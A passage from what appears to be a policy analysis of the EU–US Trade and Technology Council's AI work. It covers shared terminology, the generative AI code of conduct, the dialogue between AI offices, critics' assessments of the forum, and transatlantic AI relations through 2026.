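Suppose the hiring tool has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant and a 20 per cent chance of finding a strong one whom a recruiter would have missed. The AI RMF's general definition of risk covers both, treating the second as an opportunity, while the Act's definition covers only the wrongful rejection. But NIST adds that, for negative impacts, risk depends on the magnitude of the harm and its likelihood, which is nearly the same as the Act's definition.

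The bigger disagreements are about which harms count and who decides how much risk is acceptable. A glossary entry could have described these disagreements, even though it could not have resolved them. The experts could have printed the two existing definitions of risk side by side, as they did for dozens of other terms in 2023, and left the final column blank. That would not have interfered with anyone's legislation, so the stated reason explains why there is no shared definition of risk but not why there is no comparison.

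### Did silence mean consensus?

Of the 65 terms in the first edition, 24 attracted no comments, which the experts took as "evidence of an emerging consensus" on those terms. The 24 amended terms are a different group.

The inference is weak. If each of the 34 contributions had dealt with two of the 65 terms, picked at random, the chance that any one contribution missed a given term would be 63/65. The expected number of terms missed by all 34 would then be 65 × (63/65)³⁴, or about 22. That is close to the 24 the experts found, and the calculation doesn't assume agreement of any kind. Real contributors don't choose at random, and some surely wrote about more than two terms. Still, with so few contributions, one should expect a good number of terms to receive no comment.

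Some of the silence probably reflects agreement, since people are unlikely to dispute the definition of "structured data". But the experts could have checked by asking people to accept or reject each definition.

### Who has used the list since?

Officials told stakeholders at a 2023 event that the TTC "will not produce standards", according to the event's one-page summary, *TTC Working Group 1* (EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, 2023). The definitions could therefore have an effect only if standards bodies, legislators or others used them.

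Researchers have made at least some use of the shared definitions. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to find out how people distinguish an AI model from an AI system, a distinction that matters because the AI Act gives the providers of each different duties. They quote the second edition's definition of "model" as an example of treating the model as a core component of a system. But it is one of many examples, and they propose their own definition. Their history of the main definitions runs from a standard AI textbook by Russell and Norvig, through the OECD, to ISO/IEC, NIST and the AI Act, and does not include the TTC list.

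There is less evidence that the TTC list influenced legislation. Adams and colleagues trace nearly all existing and proposed legal definitions of AI to four families: the 2018 US defence act, the OECD's definition, a 2019 US bill on automated decisions, and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI. The TTC list is not on their timeline. They concentrate on the United States, so its absence is only modest evidence about Europe. In any case, the AI Act's main definitions were final before the list's second edition came out.

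NIST has a separate glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, which it released as a beta spreadsheet. NIST's *Glossary* page describes it as an aid to applying the AI RMF. An American company using the framework would probably consult this glossary first.

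## How useful was the AI work, and what became of it?

The shared definitions had little visible influence outside the Trade and Technology Council (TTC). Two other AI projects had a better chance of having some. The TTC announced a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI at its Luleå meeting in May 2023, but the G7 published its own code within five months. The EU and US agreed at Leuven in April 2024 to a dialogue between the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, but the US institute had a new name and mission by June 2025.

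### The code of conduct

Margrethe Vestager, one of the European co-chairs, announced the code at Luleå. ChatGPT had been out for six months and the AI Act was still years from taking effect, so she wanted something that companies could sign in the meantime. The two sides were to produce a draft within weeks and invite other countries to join.

In *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, a policy brief for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Brattberg (2024) credits a joint EU–US code "established within the framework of the TTC" with having "laid the foundation" for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The dates don't fit this well, because G7 leaders launched the process at their summit of 19–21 May 2023, more than a week before the Luleå meeting. At most, the TTC's work could have influenced the code of conduct that the process produced on 30 October.

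The two sides also probably never finished a code of their own. The only code in Brattberg's bibliography is the G7's. Belton and Gruenig's paper for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, *The Future of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council* (2025), lists only "initial conversations on the AI code of conduct" among the TTC's results, which seems closer to the truth. In the AI passage of the Leuven statement, which the USTR published in April 2024, the co-chairs encouraged developers to apply the Hiroshima code and did not mention a separate transatlantic one.

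The G7 code lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. They include testing models before release, watching for misuse afterwards, reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do, securing them against theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. Much of this resembles the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven American companies in July 2023, and those commitments are at least as plausible a source as the TTC talks. The talks may have helped officials from Brussels and Washington arrive at the G7 with similar ideas. That would be a useful contribution, though much smaller than laying the code's foundation.

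The G7 code did at least gain a reporting system. The OECD opened it in February 2025, and companies can use it to describe how they apply the code.

### The dialogue between the two AI offices

The partners in the second case had different powers. The European AI Office is part of the Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The US AI Safety Institute belonged to NIST and tested models by agreement with their developers. At Leuven they agreed to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, potential risks and future trends.

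The two offices held their first technical meeting in Washington in July 2024. They discussed watermarks for AI-generated content, public computing infrastructure, and uses of AI for the public good such as weather modelling. In November they joined eight other members in San Francisco to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, which ran a trial of joint testing. The trial came closer to the roadmap's "interoperable" tests than anything the TTC produced, but it was a multilateral project.

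The United States then changed course. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), an analysis from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, notes that President Trump repealed an AI security regulation on the first day of his new term. The regulation was the October 2023 executive order that had imposed reporting duties on developers. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center's new tasks included testing AI for national security risks, assessing foreign systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

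The European AI Office enforces exactly the kind of rules that the last task seems to refer to. The two bodies still have reasons to share findings, since both need to know, for example, how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. But it is unclear whether their dialogue continued under the new mission.

In 2024 Brattberg suggested moving promising TTC work to agencies, where less cooperative political leaders would find it harder to dismantle. The institute's history counts against this idea, because the institute survived but the administration could change its purpose with an announcement.

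### Judging the forum and judging the AI work

Defenders of the TTC tend to start with the contacts it created. Bernd Lange, who chaired the European Parliament's trade committee, told Table.Media's *Review of the EU-US TTC* (2024) that the most important thing about the forum was its existence. He recalled that official contact had stopped during the first Trump administration, and that he had to meet an acquaintance from the Commerce Department in secret.

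Their best example is the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Institut Montaigne's *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy* (2025), which draws on interviews in Brussels, reports that earlier cooperation on export controls had involved little more than meeting for coffee on the sidelines of international meetings. The TTC gave officials a regular channel, which they used to align restrictions on exports to Russia. Echikson and Lilkov caution that both sides make their major decisions on export controls outside the TTC, and that EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 governments.

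The episode is good evidence that a habit of regular contact helps two sides respond to a crisis when they already want the same thing. It is weak evidence that such contact helps with AI, where the two sides were writing different kinds of rules and had no emergency to make them act quickly.

The critics accept the credit for sanctions and find little else. Barfield (2024), in *The Trade and Technology Council*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), reports complaints from industry and civil society that the forum was "long on plans and short on results". Meetings planned future results, and the next meetings planned some more. The critics blame several things:

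- **Size and pace.** Ten working groups overlapped, and a ministerial every six months created pressure to announce something. Some of the results that Institut Montaigne's interviewees remembered were largely cosmetic.
- **No binding force.** Officials could not conclude binding agreements, so a change of government could undo their work.
- **Avoidance of hard disputes.** The two sides moved their quarrel over American green subsidies to a separate task force. According to Brattberg, the EU also repeatedly refused to discuss its laws on digital platforms in the TTC.
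- **Weak links with outsiders.** Companies held much of the relevant knowledge about AI and semiconductors but had few chances to contribute and little incentive to share data.

Echikson and Lilkov divide opinion into "minimalists", who thought dialogue was enough, and "maximalists", who wanted the forum to confront disputes before they grew. The two camps more or less agree on what happened but disagree about what the TTC was for.

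Judgements of the AI work are often kinder than judgements of the forum, as the table shows.

| Assessment | The forum as a whole | The AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Barfield | Marginal influence apart from sanctions | Excellent preliminary work on standards, but the EU legislated regardless |
| Echikson and Lilkov | Few concrete results; worth saving if reformed | Common terms, but the two sides remained far apart |
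| Brattberg | Mixed; good for contact, poor at settling trade disputes | Among the most significant achievements |
| PISM | Limited successes, better exchange of information | A unified approach to terminology |
| Belton and Gruenig | Limited progress | Technology was the most successful area, but outside the paper's scope |
| Institut Montaigne | Six areas of benefit, mostly in economic security | Not one of the six |

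Some of the praise looks too generous. Brattberg credits the roadmap with advancing a "unified transatlantic approach" to AI governance, but the joint statements never announced the roadmap's repository of tests or tracker of risks. PISM calls the terminology "unified", although it left out risk and harm.

Barfield's complaint that the EU legislated anyway seems unfair, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act before the first ministerial and the TTC's texts always protected each side's freedom to legislate. The better criticism is that the two sides named no AI standard for cooperation in their joint statements, even though the forum could have made a difference on standards without changing the law.

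Not all the general explanations fit the AI work either. Institut Montaigne's interviewees complained that European specialists often faced American generalists from the State Department. But on AI, NIST sent people who worked on the subject, and the experts produced a document. The six-month rhythm may even have helped them, since a group can finish a list of definitions by a deadline.

Institut Montaigne's most telling example is a rule on exports of advanced AI chips and models that the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule gave ten EU countries easy access to American chips and put the other 17 in a more restricted tier, although all 27 belong to a single market. The decision was of great importance to European AI, but a friendly administration that had helped found the TTC did not coordinate it there. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.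 Export controls were not the AI experts' responsibility, so the episode doesn't show how well the roadmap worked.

### How the meetings ended

At Leuven, the co-chairs reaffirmed the importance of the TTC and said they would adapt it. No ministerial meeting followed, although by PISM's count at least one should have taken place in late 2024 or early 2025. Belton and Gruenig report that Maroš Šefčovič, the incoming trade commissioner, offered in November 2024 to "revamp" the forum.

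In March 2025 PISM thought the TTC would most likely end quietly. It reasoned that abolishing the TTC would require a formal step by one side, and that the forum was too obscure for the new administration to bother when ignoring the meetings would be simpler. That is apparently what happened. In May 2025 Institut Montaigne called the TTC "effectively defunct" and noted that neither side had formally declared its end.

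Both of the main proposals of 2025 aimed to preserve a smaller form of cooperation. In January, Belton and Gruenig set out three scenarios: cooperation, competition and chaos. In one version of the chaos scenario, ministers would hand the forum over to officials. Belton and Gruenig thought this might be tolerable, since some dialogue would continue. Their concrete suggestions concern climate and trade. One is to make different methods of measuring the carbon in traded goods interoperable, which is much the same idea as the one behind the AI roadmap. They warned that this would need a clear business case.

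Institut Montaigne wanted to replace the twice-yearly political meetings with practical talks between the agencies responsible for each subject. On AI, it proposed moving the debate from regulation to cooperation on innovation. The EU would make agreements with American companies for particular projects and give developers room to experiment and correct mistakes while training models. It would also keep working on AI standards with international partners and try to align them with European law. This standards work would resemble the TTC's, except that the EU would look for partners wherever it could find them.

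### The rules since 2025

Meanwhile, both texts that the roadmap had tried to connect came under revision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. For uses such as recruitment, the duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that supporting standards and guidance were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest, which would give the hiring firm from the earlier examples up to 16 more months.

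The main reason for the proposal was that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were running late. In 2025 they still hadn't finished the standards that American and European officials had hoped in 2022 to bring closer together. The delay left time for cooperation, but the Trade and Technology Council had stopped meeting by then.

The US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. After such a revision, the framework's idea of fairness could match the European requirements less closely than it did in NIST's crosswalk. NIST has also turned to security, publishing a preliminary draft in December 2025 on applying its cybersecurity framework to AI.

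The gap between the EU's binding rules and the US's voluntary ones remains. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) describes the same contrast that TTC officials faced in 2021.

### From trustworthy AI to access and supply chains

By 2026 the two governments were arguing mostly about other things. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) describes a European AI policy shaped by promises meant to avert American tariffs and export controls, including promises to buy large volumes of American AI chips. In April Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said in Brussels that removing the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, would remedy "90 percent of issues" in joint AI leadership, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Official to Europe* (2026). In June the American ambassador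 urged Europe to side with Washington in an "AI war" with China, according to AFP's *EU should side with Washington in ‘AI war’ with China* (2026).

Later that month, US authorities forced the American developer Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds. The EU had been negotiating access to one of them, Mythos, for its cybersecurity agency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said Europe was "not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). On 17 June Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told G7 and technology leaders in Evian that Europe and the US needed to be "strong partners in AI" because European citizens and companies should be able to use the best models safely (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). The models became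 available again on 1 July.

The United States offered the EU a partnership within days of the speech. *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*, a Chinese report by 李 that relays American coverage, describes a one-page draft with three aims: "innovation-friendly" regulation, cooperation on developing and exporting AI technology, and more investment in both directions. Some member states feared that Washington would use the partnership to promote American products. Delo.ua's *США запропонували Євросоюзу створити альянс у сфері ШІ для боротьби проти Китаю*, which cites Bloomberg, notes that the draft contained few details.

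On 25 June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, after months of internal deliberation, according to MLex's *EU joins US-initiative to bolster AI tech supply chains* (2026). *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that the Commission confirmed the declaration is not legally binding. It also reports French criticism that the declaration was an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Global Times has an obvious interest in the dispute, but the article attributes both points to Euronews.

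Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, argues that EU and US policies are moving closer while trust falls. Scott cites similar action on teenagers' use of social media and on Google's app store, and includes AI governance in the trend. According to Scott, the turning point for European officials was the American attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026, which had nothing to do with technology. After that, cooperation became a "non-starter" even where the two sides wanted similar things.

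The EU and the US have converged on AI only loosely. The Commission has tried to delay some of its rules, and a US administration hostile to regulation has restricted access to AI models. The two sides now differ less in how much they intervene, but this doesn't help a company use one bias test in both markets.

### Who does the TTC's AI work now?

None of the newer bilateral channels has clearly taken over the Council's AI work. Pax Silica covers minerals, energy, manufacturing and the security of AI supply. The June draft mentions regulation, but the reports describe no plan for shared tests, definitions or records of risk. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, finds that existing transatlantic institutions support dialogue and joint research reasonably well but have not produced a formal, lasting partnership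 on AI.

Multilateral bodies do some of this work. The OECD runs a catalogue of tools and a monitor of AI incidents, the ISO/IEC committee writes international standards, and the network of safety institutes let governments try out joint tests. All of these can continue without a special EU–US relationship, but none exists to reconcile the AI Act with the AI RMF.

The EU has meanwhile focused more on its own capacity. At a meeting in Dublin in November 2026, its leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI, mostly about investment and dependence on others. European Council President António Costa also called for international cooperation on AI governance. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the leaders will return to the subject in February 2027.

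That same week, the United States was trying to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact, for endorsement in San Francisco on 15 November. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the terminology on superintelligence, and the risk to their regulatory autonomy. The TTC had seen similar disputes over definitions and autonomy.
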